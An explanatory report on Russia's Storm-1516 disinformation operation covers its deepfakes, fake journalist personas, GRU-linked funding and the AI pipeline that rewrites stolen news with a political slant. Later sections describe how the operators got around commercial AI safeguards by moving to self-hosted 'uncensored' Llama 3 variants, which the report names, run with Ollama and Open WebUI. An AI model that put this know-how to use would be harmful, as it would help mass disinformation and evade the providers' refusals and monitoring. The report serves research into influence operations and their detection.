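# AI-generated media, deepfakes and fake journalists in Storm-1516 operations

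## What is Storm-1516, and what was reported about its use of AI in April 2026?

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation that has spread invented news stories to Western audiences since at least August 2023. Its operators make videos, forge documents, build websites that look like newspapers and pay other people to post the results, and they try to hide the Russian origin. Western officials believe that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, backs the operation. One of its central figures is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who has lived in Russia since 2016. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reported, based on files that hackers took from Dougan's devices, that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his work.

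Storm-1516's first known story appeared in August 2023. A fictitious journalist called Mohammed Al-Alawi claimed that the mother-in-law of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a property in an Egyptian seaside resort for $5 million. In December the operators followed up with a man posing as Al-Alawi's brother, who accused the Ukrainian intelligence services of murdering the reporter over the claim. Egyptian newspapers ran this second story, probably for money, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it.

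Many of the later stories share a plot in which Zelensky or someone close to him steals Western aid and spends it on luxuries, including two yachts, a casino in Cyprus, a hotel in the French ski resort of Courchevel, and Hitler's mountain retreat. The purpose is fairly plain, since voters who think their taxes paid for a yacht will be less willing to send more aid, and Russia gains if the aid stops.

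Elections are the other main target. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, cites at least 20 operations against elections from a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that detects foreign digital interference. They aimed to smear a candidate, help parties friendly to Moscow or cast doubt on the vote. The operators targeted the American presidential election in 2024 and the German and Moldovan elections in 2025.

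They have since widened their range of targets. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines 45 campaigns against Armenia and its leaders, with storylines ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. DFRLab's later *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) covers an attempt to make other countries doubt that the Baltic states can defend themselves. In August 2026 they targeted Raphaël Glucksmann, a French presidential hopeful, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. Shortly before the American midterms in November, they spread fabricated claims about three Democratic Senate candidates, according to *Russian Storm-1516 influence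 operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News.

### Names and boundary

Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina identified the operation in December 2023, according to EDMO, and Microsoft later named it Storm-1516. The label was meant to be temporary, as gnidaproject's *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* also notes, because Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for groups its analysts do not yet fully understand. In March 2025 Microsoft renamed the operation Neva Flood, using "Flood", its family name for influence operations, but Storm-1516 remains the usual name outside the company.

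Sources differ on how CopyCop, a network of fake news websites tied to Dougan, relates to Storm-1516. The security company Recorded Future uses the two names for the same thing, for instance in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). VIGINUM treats CopyCop as one network that takes part in Storm-1516's operations, alongside throwaway social media accounts and paid influencers.

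The two sides probably disagree because they start from different evidence. Recorded Future tracks infrastructure, and in that report it identified at least 200 new websites. An analyst who starts from websites and servers will find Dougan's network at the centre. VIGINUM starts from individual false stories and traces how they spread. Many of these stories appear first on a social media account and reach one of Dougan's sites later, if at all. Neither approach is wrong, but a count of CopyCop articles cannot be compared directly with a count of Storm-1516 stories, because dozens of articles can repeat a single false story.

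It is also unclear where Storm-1516 ends and other Russian operations begin. gnidaproject considers it almost certainly an offshoot of Lakhta, the influence project of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded Russia's best-known "troll factory". Other Russian operations work alongside it. Documents from a Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, show its staff tracking how far one Storm-1516 story had spread, according to *Bloomberg*, a digest by the Ukrainian outlet Babel of a Bloomberg article from June 2026. Imitation of a well-known news brand doesn't reliably identify Storm-1516 either, because a separate Russian operation, Doppelganger, cloned the websites of *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*. Storm-1516 began imitating news brands in earnest in April 2025. By that December, the monitoring company NewsGuard had found nine outlets whose branding it had stolen, according to Euromaidan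 Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025).

### Terms for the AI techniques

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, sound or video. A large language model, the kind that handles text, can write an article on instruction, translate it, or rewrite someone else's article with a different slant.

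A deepfake is video or audio in which AI has created or altered a person's face, speech or voice. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), the government body that monitors and rebuts Russian disinformation, also uses the term "partial deepfake". Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare* explains that this means a real video to which someone has added an AI-generated voice or scenes. The distinction is useful because many Storm-1516 items contain some genuine footage. Voice cloning software analyses recordings of a person and can then read out any script in a voice that resembles theirs.

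A persona is an invented or stolen identity, such as a reporter or a whistleblower, that the operators present as the source of a story. Creating one does not require AI. The operation filmed actors as personas in late 2023 and began using AI-generated personas and deepfakes in early 2024, according to NewsGuard's account in Euromaidan Press. It continued to use actors after that. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) describes performers filmed in St Petersburg who pose as a Hungarian citizen or an American veteran, with AI used for the face only in some cases.

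### Bloomberg's investigation

In late April 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation that described Storm-1516 as Russia's most powerful weapon in the disinformation war. Its reporters identified more than 190 fabricated stories published online since August 2023. According to *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, a summary by the independent Russian outlet Meduza, more than 40 percent of the stories targeted Ukraine and about a third targeted elections in other countries. Many of the stories about Ukraine concern Zelensky personally. In one, he buys his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa, and an Iranian drone then hits it.

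The videos follow a template. Someone presented as a witness or victim makes an accusation, a forged document supports it, and the video often takes the form of a news report. Meduza adds that the operators process both sound and picture with AI. "Process" could mean creating a wholly synthetic speaker, laying a cloned voice over real footage, or slightly altering a real clip, and these involve very different amounts of AI.

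In a podcast the following month, Holder and Baker's *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Stephanie Baker described how to recognise the stories. They take a pro-Kremlin angle and come from a "whistleblower" or an obscure news site, and nobody can check the source. The receipts contain spelling mistakes. In some videos the speaker's head does not move with the body, or the lips are out of sync with the words. A video about Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, supposedly buying a Bugatti went viral despite visible AI flaws and a misspelled invoice. Baker also said that the fakes had become much harder to spot within a year.

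Reporters who look for a familiar template will find stories that fit it and may miss any that the operators made differently. The figure of 190 is therefore best read as a minimum, and the videos may vary somewhat more than the reporting suggests.

The finding that drew the most attention was that the operators produced stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of the same quarter a year earlier. In late March and early April, new stories appeared almost every day, compared with an average of about six a month since August 2023. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025), NewsGuard's earlier review of a database of 400 false claims about the war, found that Storm-1516 was already becoming more prolific in 2025, when Russian influence operations overtook official state media as the largest source of such claims.

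AI may have contributed to the doubling by making videos cheaper to produce, but the timing of elections is another possible explanation. Hungary voted on 12 April 2026, and several dozen of the items targeted that election, which Viktor Orbán lost to Péter Magyar. More than 25 concerned Armenia, where a vote was due in June. But the quarter used for comparison also included an election, Germany's in February 2025, which the operators had targeted too. Election timing may therefore explain the burst around the Hungarian vote without explaining the whole rise. Bloomberg also relayed a claim by Ukrainian intelligence that the GRU's Unit 29155 had paid for the AI tools.

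### The Ukrainian statement of 24 April

The CCD published a statement on AI and Russian disinformation on 24 April, shortly before Bloomberg's article came out. The two have different subjects, though people sometimes mention them together. The CCD described Russian AI video in general. As reported in Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, its statement did not name Storm-1516 or discuss invented journalists or stock footage spliced into real news clips.

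It did contain a finding from Sensity AI, a company that specialises in detecting deepfakes. Sensity's researchers had identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos, which they interpreted as a modular system with separate messages for different audiences. They called this system a "narrative kill chain". Videos for soldiers are about collapsing fronts and the futility of resistance. Those for civilians are intended to exhaust them and make Russian terms seem acceptable. Those for Western viewers demonise Ukraine and its refugees and question the value of supporting the country.

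Only the part about Western audiences overlaps much with Bloomberg's findings. The CCD adds the breakdown by audience and its view that Russia ultimately wants to create so much confusion that people can dismiss any true recording as a deepfake, including evidence of real crimes. That view is an interpretation by a government at war with Russia. The CCD took the number of videos from Sensity.

The Ukrainian Week credits Microsoft with recording more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026. It then applies to those videos the same shares, over 40 percent and about a third, that Meduza gives for Bloomberg's 190 stories. Two or three separate findings seem to have been combined, and until they are separated, 1,000 is not a reliable estimate of how many videos Storm-1516 itself made.

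The evidence for the fake reporters and recycled footage comes from other sources. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es (2026) interviewed a journalist, surnamed Liboreiro, whose name and newsroom the operators had used in March 2026 for a story that Magyar had attacked Donald Trump. In July 2025, for a false story about Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, the operators combined years-old footage from the news agency AFP with AI-generated voices. They also used a Getty stock photograph as the portrait of a supposed surgeon, but investigators found no record of such a person. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that the operators had also impersonated several French journalists to spread their stories about the Macrons.

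### One story from invention to spread

A false story from April 2026 built on a real theft. In March, thieves had taken three paintings, by Cézanne, Renoir and Matisse, from a museum near Parma in Italy. The operators falsely placed the Cézanne in Zelensky's office, and accounts that spread the story added that he had received it from the mafia.

Somebody then fabricated evidence by taking a genuine clip that Zelensky had posted and replacing the picture on the wall behind him, a work by the Ukrainian artist Andriy Chebotaru, with the stolen Cézanne. The altered clip appeared in a video made to look like a BBC News report, which claimed the painting had been spotted in Zelensky's address of 16 April. The BBC confirmed that the report was fake, according to Full Fact's *Fake BBC News report about stolen Cézanne painting appearing in Zelenskyy video* (2026). An editor can make a swap like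 this with generative AI or ordinary video software.

Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE BBC Report Purported to Prove Zelenskyy Had Stolen Cézanne Painting*, found the claim in an X post dated 21 April. Other stories are planted in more stages. Holder and Baker describe how the operators spread a claim that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. They began with an Instagram video of a supposed former employee, then placed the story as paid content with a Nigerian outlet and on DC Weekly, a site run from Moscow. Zelenska was in Canada on the day of the alleged purchase.

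After the Cézanne video was planted, Russian news sites, Telegram channels and bot accounts on X and Facebook spread it, according to Ukrinform's *Russians spreading fake claim of stolen Cézanne painting in Zelensky’s office*. The Latvian news site bb.lv reported in *Stolen Painting* (2026) that the video drew more than 400,000 views on one profile within a few hours. On 24 April, France 24 linked the fake to Storm-1516, and Schumann (2026), in *Does Zelenskyy have a stolen painting in his office?*, attributed it to a coordinated disinformation campaign. The video was still circulating on Facebook, Instagram and X five days later, when Full Fact published its check.

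## Who builds and pays for the AI tools?

The available evidence suggests that Russian military intelligence (the GRU) gave money to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) in Moscow, and that Dougan used this support to run fake news websites and, from 2024, a server with its own AI tools. Some parts of this account are much better supported than others. Journalists have seen records of payments for Dougan's websites, for example, but the claim that the GRU paid for the AI itself rests mainly on statements by governments and on documents that an intelligence service chose to share.

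### The documents of October 2024

Catherine Belton of *The Washington Post* published the first detailed account, which the Sun Journal in Maine reprinted. A European intelligence service had shared more than 150 documents with the *Post*, most from between March 2021 and August 2024. They mainly concern three men. Valery Korovin heads the CGE, which the far-right Russian ideologue Alexander Dugin founded. Yuri Khoroshenky served as Korovin's deputy under the name Khoroshevsky and, according to the documents, is a senior figure in military intelligence. The CGE paid Dougan and several other foreigners in Moscow for pro-Russian reporting.

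Korovin had wanted a project like this since at least June 2019, when he wrote to Russia's defence ministry proposing that his centre organise "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". By March 2021 he was describing himself and Dougan as one team. Khoroshenky set many of the tasks. He once demanded that Dougan and the other foreigners report within an hour that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, promising bonuses. From April 2022 he also paid money directly into Dougan's Moscow bank account.

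Dougan depended on Korovin and Khoroshenky for money and for support in his long effort to become a Russian citizen. He faced criminal charges in the United States, and the two men pointed out that he had few other options. He obtained citizenship in summer 2023.

By then Dougan was already using AI to fill his website DC Weekly, but he relied on Western technology. In spring 2024 his sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems, and a block took one of his domains, Chicago Chronicle, offline. Dougan asked Korovin, the GRU officer, for money to build a powerful server that could generate the content itself. Some of Korovin's payments came after these difficulties began, and the new server started running that summer.

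A commercial AI company can refuse a request, look at what a customer is generating or close the account. It has no such control over a model running on Dougan's own server. Clint Watts, who leads Microsoft's threat analysis team, told the *Post* that Dougan knew in-house production made detection and restrictions less likely.

The documents are detailed and cover more than three years, so they would be laborious to forge. But the intelligence service selected them to demonstrate Russian interference, and readers cannot check what it left out. Khoroshenky appears in the documents only as Khoroshevsky. Two European security officials, who spoke anonymously, supplied his real name and placed him in Unit 29155, the part of the GRU that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare. The documents are therefore good evidence that this man paid Dougan, but his exact post depends on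 the officials' word.

Public material supports part of the account. In gnidaproject's *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, the researchers write that they had been very sceptical about Korovin's involvement until the *Post* article came out. They then found the programme of an October 2022 conference in Moscow, which names Korovin and Dougan and lists Khoroshevsky as the CGE's deputy director. Recordings of the event show his name card on the table but apparently not him. The programme predates the article by two years and did not come from an intelligence service, so it is useful independent evidence that someone with this name and title existed, at least on paper, but it does not show whether he worked for the GRU.

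### What the American and French governments found

On 31 December 2024, the American government sanctioned the CGE and Korovin. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, gives the most specific public account of who paid for the AI tools. According to the Treasury, the CGE built a server to host generative AI software and the material it produced, because foreign web-hosting services would have blocked the activity. GRU money helped build and maintain the server, supported at least 100 websites and covered part of the rent for the apartment that housed it. Korovin played a key role in coordinating the payments.

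A state operation can run its AI from an apartment because rewriting news articles does not require a data centre. gnidaproject thinks the group may have installed an open-source language model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's permission. This is an inference from the Treasury's description of the server, which did not name a model.

The Treasury made its claims confidently but published no evidence for them. It also did not say whether it had relied on its own intelligence or on the documents the *Post* had seen, so its account may not independently confirm the *Post*'s. However, the Treasury did mention the apartment rent, which does not appear in the *Post*'s article.

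The findings mention a GRU officer but name neither him nor Dougan. They refer instead to "U.S.-based facilitators" who received some of the money. gnidaproject's researchers later concluded that this phrase almost certainly meant Dougan, but he had lived in Russia for eight years by then. Either the Treasury used the phrase loosely or it meant people in America whom it has not identified.

GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* raised the question of whether the Treasury was describing Storm-1516 at all. The Treasury's findings did not use that name. Russian officials denied all the allegations.

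The French agency VIGINUM studied 77 of the operation's false stories and, in its May 2025 report, confirmed through technical evidence that Dougan's websites were involved in almost all of them. It also found that he had registered at least 84 domain names on 10 May 2024. VIGINUM could establish this without relying on the documents, and it fits their account of an operation that was expanding and rebuilding that spring.

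VIGINUM was more careful about the people above Dougan. It found close ties between him, Korovin, Khoroshenky and the CGE, but could not confirm that the think tank was directly involved in the operation. It called Khoroshenky a "potential officer" of Unit 29155 whom others had publicly accused of financing and coordinating Storm-1516. VIGINUM is a strong source on Dougan's infrastructure, but it cited the *Post* and the Treasury on funding, so it should not count as a third independent source for GRU funding. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published the same day, used firmer language than VIGINUM and described Storm-1516 as a creation of Russia.

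### The Ukrainian claim

The Ukrainian claim that Bloomberg relayed in April 2026 covers Storm-1516's servers as well as its AI tools. According to Meduza's summary, it also names Oleg Kushnir as the head of Unit 29155 and Khoroshenky as the operation's coordinator. The claim is broader than the 2024 accounts from the *Post* and the Treasury, which described a particular server, because it covers the operation's AI tools in general. The Ukrainian Week understands these to include the tools for making videos.

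Its version also gives Khoroshenky a narrower job, coordinating between Storm-1516 and a hacker group called Ember Bear rather than coordinating the whole operation. He could have done both, but any precise description of his duties is uncertain.

Ukraine has an interest in tying the fakes to Russian military intelligence. Ukrainian intelligence may also have excellent sources, but the published summaries describe no documents that would let an outsider judge. The claim is consistent with the earlier evidence but would be weak without it.

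Bloomberg also reported that the Foundation to Battle Injustice may produce some of Storm-1516's content. Yevgeny Prigozhin set it up in 2021, supposedly to document human rights abuses in the West. The evidence that it distributes the content is stronger. VIGINUM found that the foundation publishes some of its "investigations" on Dougan's websites, and that influencers with ties to it repeat almost all of the operation's stories, often within hours. VIGINUM concluded that somebody probably asks them to. None of this suggests that the foundation pays for AI tools. It appears to be a partner with its own staff and contacts, some of them inherited from Prigozhin's earlier projects.

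### The files from Dougan's devices

The best evidence about Dougan's side of the arrangement comes from a large set of files from his devices, which hackers published on 10 November 2026. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, and The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, had seen the files beforehand.

Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that a person who wished to remain anonymous gave CORRECTIV access to a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop, with messages from several chat services, emails, documents, photographs and browser data. The person said the files are incomplete. CORRECTIV spot-checked the files and compared them with other data where it could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the files.

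These checks make a wholesale forgery unlikely, but somebody could still have altered or removed individual items, and the hackers who published the man's private messages were probably hostile to him. Gaps in the files matter most for questions about money. If the files contain no record of a payment, it may never have taken place, or the hackers may not have obtained the record.

According to the files, Dougan's work for the CGE dates back to 2021, when the centre was planning a new foundation and wanted him to look after its website and video streams. He belonged to a team that Korovin gathered every few weeks in an office on Bryusov Lane in central Moscow. gnidaproject had already identified this office from photographs and videos, including one that Dougan recorded there. The meetings are one of the better-supported parts of the story because the files and these images come from different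 sources.

The financial records concern Dougan's fake websites. Hock reports that in 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running them. This matches the *Post*'s account of an officer who began paying Dougan in April 2022. However, Hock relies on earlier media reports to say that Khoroshenky belongs to Unit 29155, so the files add more to the evidence that he paid than to the evidence about who employed him.

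These payment records also do not show who paid for the AI server, because they predate it. However, the files include a working simulation of a program that Dougan developed himself to produce and spread articles in bulk with AI.

Dougan's personal finances were poor throughout. Lyndell (2026) reports in *Johnny on the spot* that when Dougan applied for a Russian residence permit in July 2022, he had to show that he had 165,000 rubles, a little under $2,000, in the bank. He did not have the money, so a friend sent him 70,000 rubles to make his bank statement look right. In later messages he complained about how little he earned and threatened to move to Belarus. Bernhard also found that Dougan had quarrelled with his superiors for several years.

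Regular payments from military intelligence most likely covered the bills for Dougan's websites and left him little to live on. Lyndell concludes that Dougan received virtually no money for his work. If so, the text side of the operation was cheap, and a state agency could easily have afforded the AI tools even if they were far beyond Dougan's own means.

### Dougan's denials

Dougan has always said he works independently. He told the *Post* in 2024 that he was not behind DC Weekly, did not know Korovin or Khoroshenky, and had no connection to the Russian government or its military intelligence. He also said that nobody sent him money for anything. He later described himself as an IT consultant for an American company and suggested that somebody had fabricated the documents. Korovin called most of the claims absurd, and Dugin denied any affiliation with the GRU.

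The denial about Korovin is false. gnidaproject found a photograph of Korovin and Dougan together at an event in 2021, and at a conference that October Korovin called Dougan "our photographer". They were still in touch in March 2026, when Dougan raged in a chat about Russian internet censorship and talked of calling on citizens to rise up. Korovin warned him that he could end up in prison and said they would discuss it when they met.

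Khoroshenky also appears in Dougan's messages. On 19 May 2022 he greeted Dougan by first name and asked him to share two items about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, the subject of a long-debunked conspiracy theory. Dougan did so at once, according to Lyndell. Dougan may have known the man only as Khoroshevsky, which would make his denial true in a very narrow sense.

NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* recounts that researchers at Clemson University traced DC Weekly to an internet address belonging to Dougan. The proof-of-payment documents also contradict his statement about money. He could argue that the payments went to the websites and not to him, but he also denied that the websites were his.

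In private, he sent the *Post* article to all his friends, joked that he loved the photograph, and became convinced that a close friend, the former British soldier Mike Jones, had leaked the information. He considered suing Jones, but he would have had little reason to look for a leaker if he believed that the documents were forgeries. This argument, unlike the evidence from the photograph and the internet address, depends on the hacked messages being genuine.

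It is harder to establish whether Dougan knew he was working for military intelligence, since Khoroshenky's official job was at a think tank. Lyndell describes Dougan trying to sell his services to security officials who had grown tired of him, so he probably knew or suspected it. The Ukrainian Week reports that the Russian state gave him a medal in December 2025 for his "fight in the information war". The EU sanctioned him the same month on the grounds that he receives Russian support and instructions for influencing elections, according to Faktenfackel's *Wie John Mark Dougan Fakes für Russland verbreitet* (2026).

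### The Presidential Administration

Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of Vladimir Putin's Presidential Administration, directs Russia's information war against the West. Their claim concerns the whole Russian effort, of which Storm-1516 is one part, and does not mean that Kiriyenko approves individual stories or pays for software.

Kiriyenko's connection to Doppelgänger, the site-cloning operation, is better documented. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's “Doppelgängers”*, draws on hacked correspondence between the Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency, the contractor that coordinated the operation. She reports that the administration set up the team in 2022 under Kiriyenko and Ilya Gambashidze, a public relations specialist.

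The case for a link with Storm-1516 comes from leaked chats and documents examined in gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*. The chats took place on a Russian workplace messaging service and very likely came from the account of Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. In one conversation she shared two reports on the success of false stories. One story claimed that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had a mansion in Marseille, and the other accused Zelensky of corruption. gnidaproject had previously attributed both stories to Storm-1516. It is certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote the reports and concludes that the team at least coordinates its work with Zakharova.

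Another part of the agency's records gives some reason for caution. Its staff prepared a folder for the Presidential Administration on the Doppelgänger group's work, and included coverage of the false story about Zelensky's yachts. Lyndell therefore attributes the story to Doppelgänger, but it had appeared on Dougan's DC Weekly, and both Bloomberg and VIGINUM attribute it to Storm-1516. The two operations may have cooperated more closely than outsiders realised, or the agency may have taken credit for somebody else's success to protect the state funding it depends on.

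So a report in an official's chat does not prove who carried out the campaign it describes. But the reports that Zakharova shared contain a detail that favours gnidaproject's reading. They refer to 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories. The term suggests business partners, and whoever wrote the reports seems to have known who these partners were.

The other person in the conversation used the code name "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations. Most of their messages concern sabotage in Western countries that would attract news coverage. GRU officers have reportedly organised similar stunts, so gnidaproject considers it highly likely that "Bernays" is connected to the service. If that inference is correct, the Presidential Administration and the GRU discussed Storm-1516's results with each other.

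"Bernays" also sent Zakharova a plan to embarrass Norway as host of the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, a meeting that Russia had hoped to host. That month Storm-1516 spread a false story about an environmental disaster in a river near the venue. The plan had instead proposed stories about migration and a shortage of accommodation. The shared target and timing suggest a common source, but they do not show that an order passed between "Bernays" and Storm-1516. gnidaproject itself says that the GRU's exact role remains unclear.

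Dougan's present role is uncertain as well. gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he has run the websites since the start of 2025, when the operators began to favour throwaway sites, each used for a single story. The researchers recognised his voice as the narrator of one campaign, so he probably still helps with content. The detailed evidence about the AI server dates from 2024, and it is much less clear who has maintained the operation's tools since then.

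## How does the network mass-produce news articles?

The operators steal real articles from other publications, have a language model rewrite them with a political slant, and publish the results on websites that look like newspapers. Nearly all of these articles are filler, including entertainment, technology and foreign news. They surround a much smaller number of invented stories, such as the one about Zelensky's yachts, that would look odd on an otherwise empty site.

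### From a stolen article to a fake newspaper

The network first chooses which articles to steal. On DC Weekly, the best known of Dougan's early sites, a language model helped by rating articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these ratings were accidentally left in published articles. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax authority received 75 for importance, with the explanation that the revelations might affect public trust in government. An article about a threat to police officers also received 75. The researchers could not tell whether the highest-rated articles were selected automatically or a person still made the final choice.

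The model then rewrites the chosen article according to instructions about tone, and translates it if necessary. Notes left in DC Weekly's articles show what slant the operators wanted. One article was to be critical of American support for the war in Ukraine and cynical about NATO and American politicians. Another was to favour Donald Trump and the Republicans and put Joe Biden and the Democrats in a bad light. The facts, people, quotations and pictures usually stayed the same, which allowed the researchers to match many articles to their originals.

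A chat model often adds a comment for the user, such as a note on how it has handled the tone. On these sites, the comment appears with the article. Researchers call these remnants prompt leaks. Software apparently publishes whatever the model produces without an editor reading it first.

Other leaks concern formatting. The operators asked the model for its text in JSON, a format that labels the headline and body so that another program can separate them. Recorded Future found a published article in which the model had failed to do this and had output a request for clarification instead. The sites run on WordPress, ordinary publishing software, and use ready-made newspaper templates. Two sites from 2025, one in Turkish and one mostly in Ukrainian, still had the template's sample title, "The World Times".

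According to Recorded Future, the operators register addresses in batches and leave the sites dormant, or let them fill up with AI-written articles, until they need one for an invented story, which may be months later. Social media accounts then share the link. Of 35 American-themed sites registered on 29 January 2025, only six had carried an invented story or attracted any mention on social media by September. The other 29 had only republished other people's news.

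One story can also appear on several sites. In March 2025, a site called Clear Story accused Zelensky of paying journalists to write negatively about Trump, citing a forged letter as evidence. It named Catherine Belton, the reporter who had exposed Dougan's funding five months earlier, as a key figure in the scheme. Two of the new American sites, USA Times News and All States News, later repeated the accusation. A reader who searched for the story would have found what looked like three newspapers confirming it.

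The operators use AI for their false stories as well as for filler. In June 2025, Silver City News published an invented "exclusive" about Russian plans for an enormous attack on Ukraine, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence. The article ended with a note from a language model describing its rewrite as a clear summary of "the original text". So the model worded the published version from an earlier draft, but the note doesn't show who wrote that draft.

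### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly existed before its operators began using AI, so researchers can compare the site before and after the change. Wack and his colleagues, most of whom work at Clemson University, downloaded its articles shortly before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023. They analyzed 22,889 articles published between April and November that year, an average of more than 90 a day.

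Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The operators replaced the name of the original publication with their own and changed little else. From 20 September, the site reworded the articles it took, most of which came from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News.

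After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months beforehand, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their main baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. A statistical test of the weekly numbers around the cut-off also found a significant jump.

It is less clear why AI would have had this effect. Copying an article is even less work than having a model rewrite it, so easier writing can't be the whole explanation. The operators may have automated the selection and publication of articles at the same time, or they may have had more suitable material to choose from. The summer slowdown would also fit a team rebuilding its system. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other internal changes may have contributed.

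Language models plausibly give operators a wider choice of material. An operator who copies articles has to find ones that already have the right slant, and only a few partisan publications supply them in large numbers. With a language model, the operator can add the slant to a neutral report or translate a Russian one.

The researchers tested whether the range of topics had grown. They used a statistical model that sorts the words in the articles into 28 topics and estimates each topic's share of each article. From these shares they calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article covers a single topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. Average entropy increased from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also increased with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

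This is only indirect evidence of a broader site. The researchers calculated entropy for each article and averaged the results, so the figure measures how mixed a typical article was. A site that covered 28 topics would score zero if each article stuck to one topic.

A second test gives clearer evidence that the subject matter changed. The researchers had another language model score how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article, then compared the average scores for June and October 2023. The score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for domestic American news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The war between Israel and Hamas began that October and could have caused some of these changes, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not establish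 whether the operators had wanted more articles about guns or the new system happened to select them.

The study ended with a preregistered survey experiment with 880 American adults. The researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Participants read material from one of the two periods, then rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

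Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the website's credibility were almost identical, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the older articles were copies of other outlets' propaganda, the AI versions roughly matched work already meant to persuade. The operators increased their output without any measurable loss of quality, at least for articles on this subject.

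### From OpenAI to Llama 3

The notice on DC Weekly is one of two main pieces of evidence that the operators started with OpenAI's models. A model's statement about its own identity can be wrong, but reporters reached a similar conclusion. In 2024, Nieman Lab quoted a press report that said Dougan had used commercial tools, including ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, to fill more than 160 sites with tens of thousands of articles. Many of the articles covered real news events.

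The access problems that led Dougan to set up his own server in 2024 were one reason to move away from these tools. He also complained that Western models were biased. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and that Russia needed to train some without the Western bias. Building a model from scratch was far beyond his means, so he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for its articles in order to fine-tune an existing Western model, which means training it further on them.

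He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, a family of open-source models from the American company Meta. Other developers have put altered copies online that no longer refuse requests and that anyone can use.

Several other traces support the move to a Llama model on the operators' own machines:

- In February 2025, a site called Bayou City News published a leftover message in which the model gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge. Recorded Future puts the limit for the Llama model it suspects at March 2023.
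- In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan showed the login page of Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models on one's own server.
- In June 2025, Dougan told French television that he no longer relied on commercial AI services. A script visible on his screen used Ollama, a program that runs language models locally.

Recorded Future went further and named two likely candidates, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. The evidence for these is much weaker. They were the two most downloaded uncensored versions, and the cut-off dates differ by two months, although the cut-off date in a model's output is often slightly wrong. It is reasonable to conclude that Dougan ran some version of Llama 3, but he could have picked a less popular one.

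The "8b" in both names stands for eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A language model this small can run on a single powerful desktop computer. Recorded Future suspects that the operators accepted lower quality in exchange for independence, because the methods that stop a model from refusing can also make it worse at following instructions. This may explain some of the botched articles. But DC Weekly had published the same kind of leftovers in 2023, when it apparently used OpenAI's models, so even with a better model, someone would probably have needed to read the articles to catch them all.

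### The expansion in 2025

Recorded Future's September 2025 report describes a network that had grown quickly. The company had already documented 94 sites aimed at Germany's election that February, and the report added at least 200 more, for a total of roughly 300 in under nine months.

| Target or type | Websites identified in 2025 |
|---|---|
| France | 141, plus an imitation of the broadcaster France Télévisions |
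| Germany | 94 |
| United States | 35 |
| "Truefact", a fictional fact-checking organisation | 9 regional sections |
| Canada | 2 |
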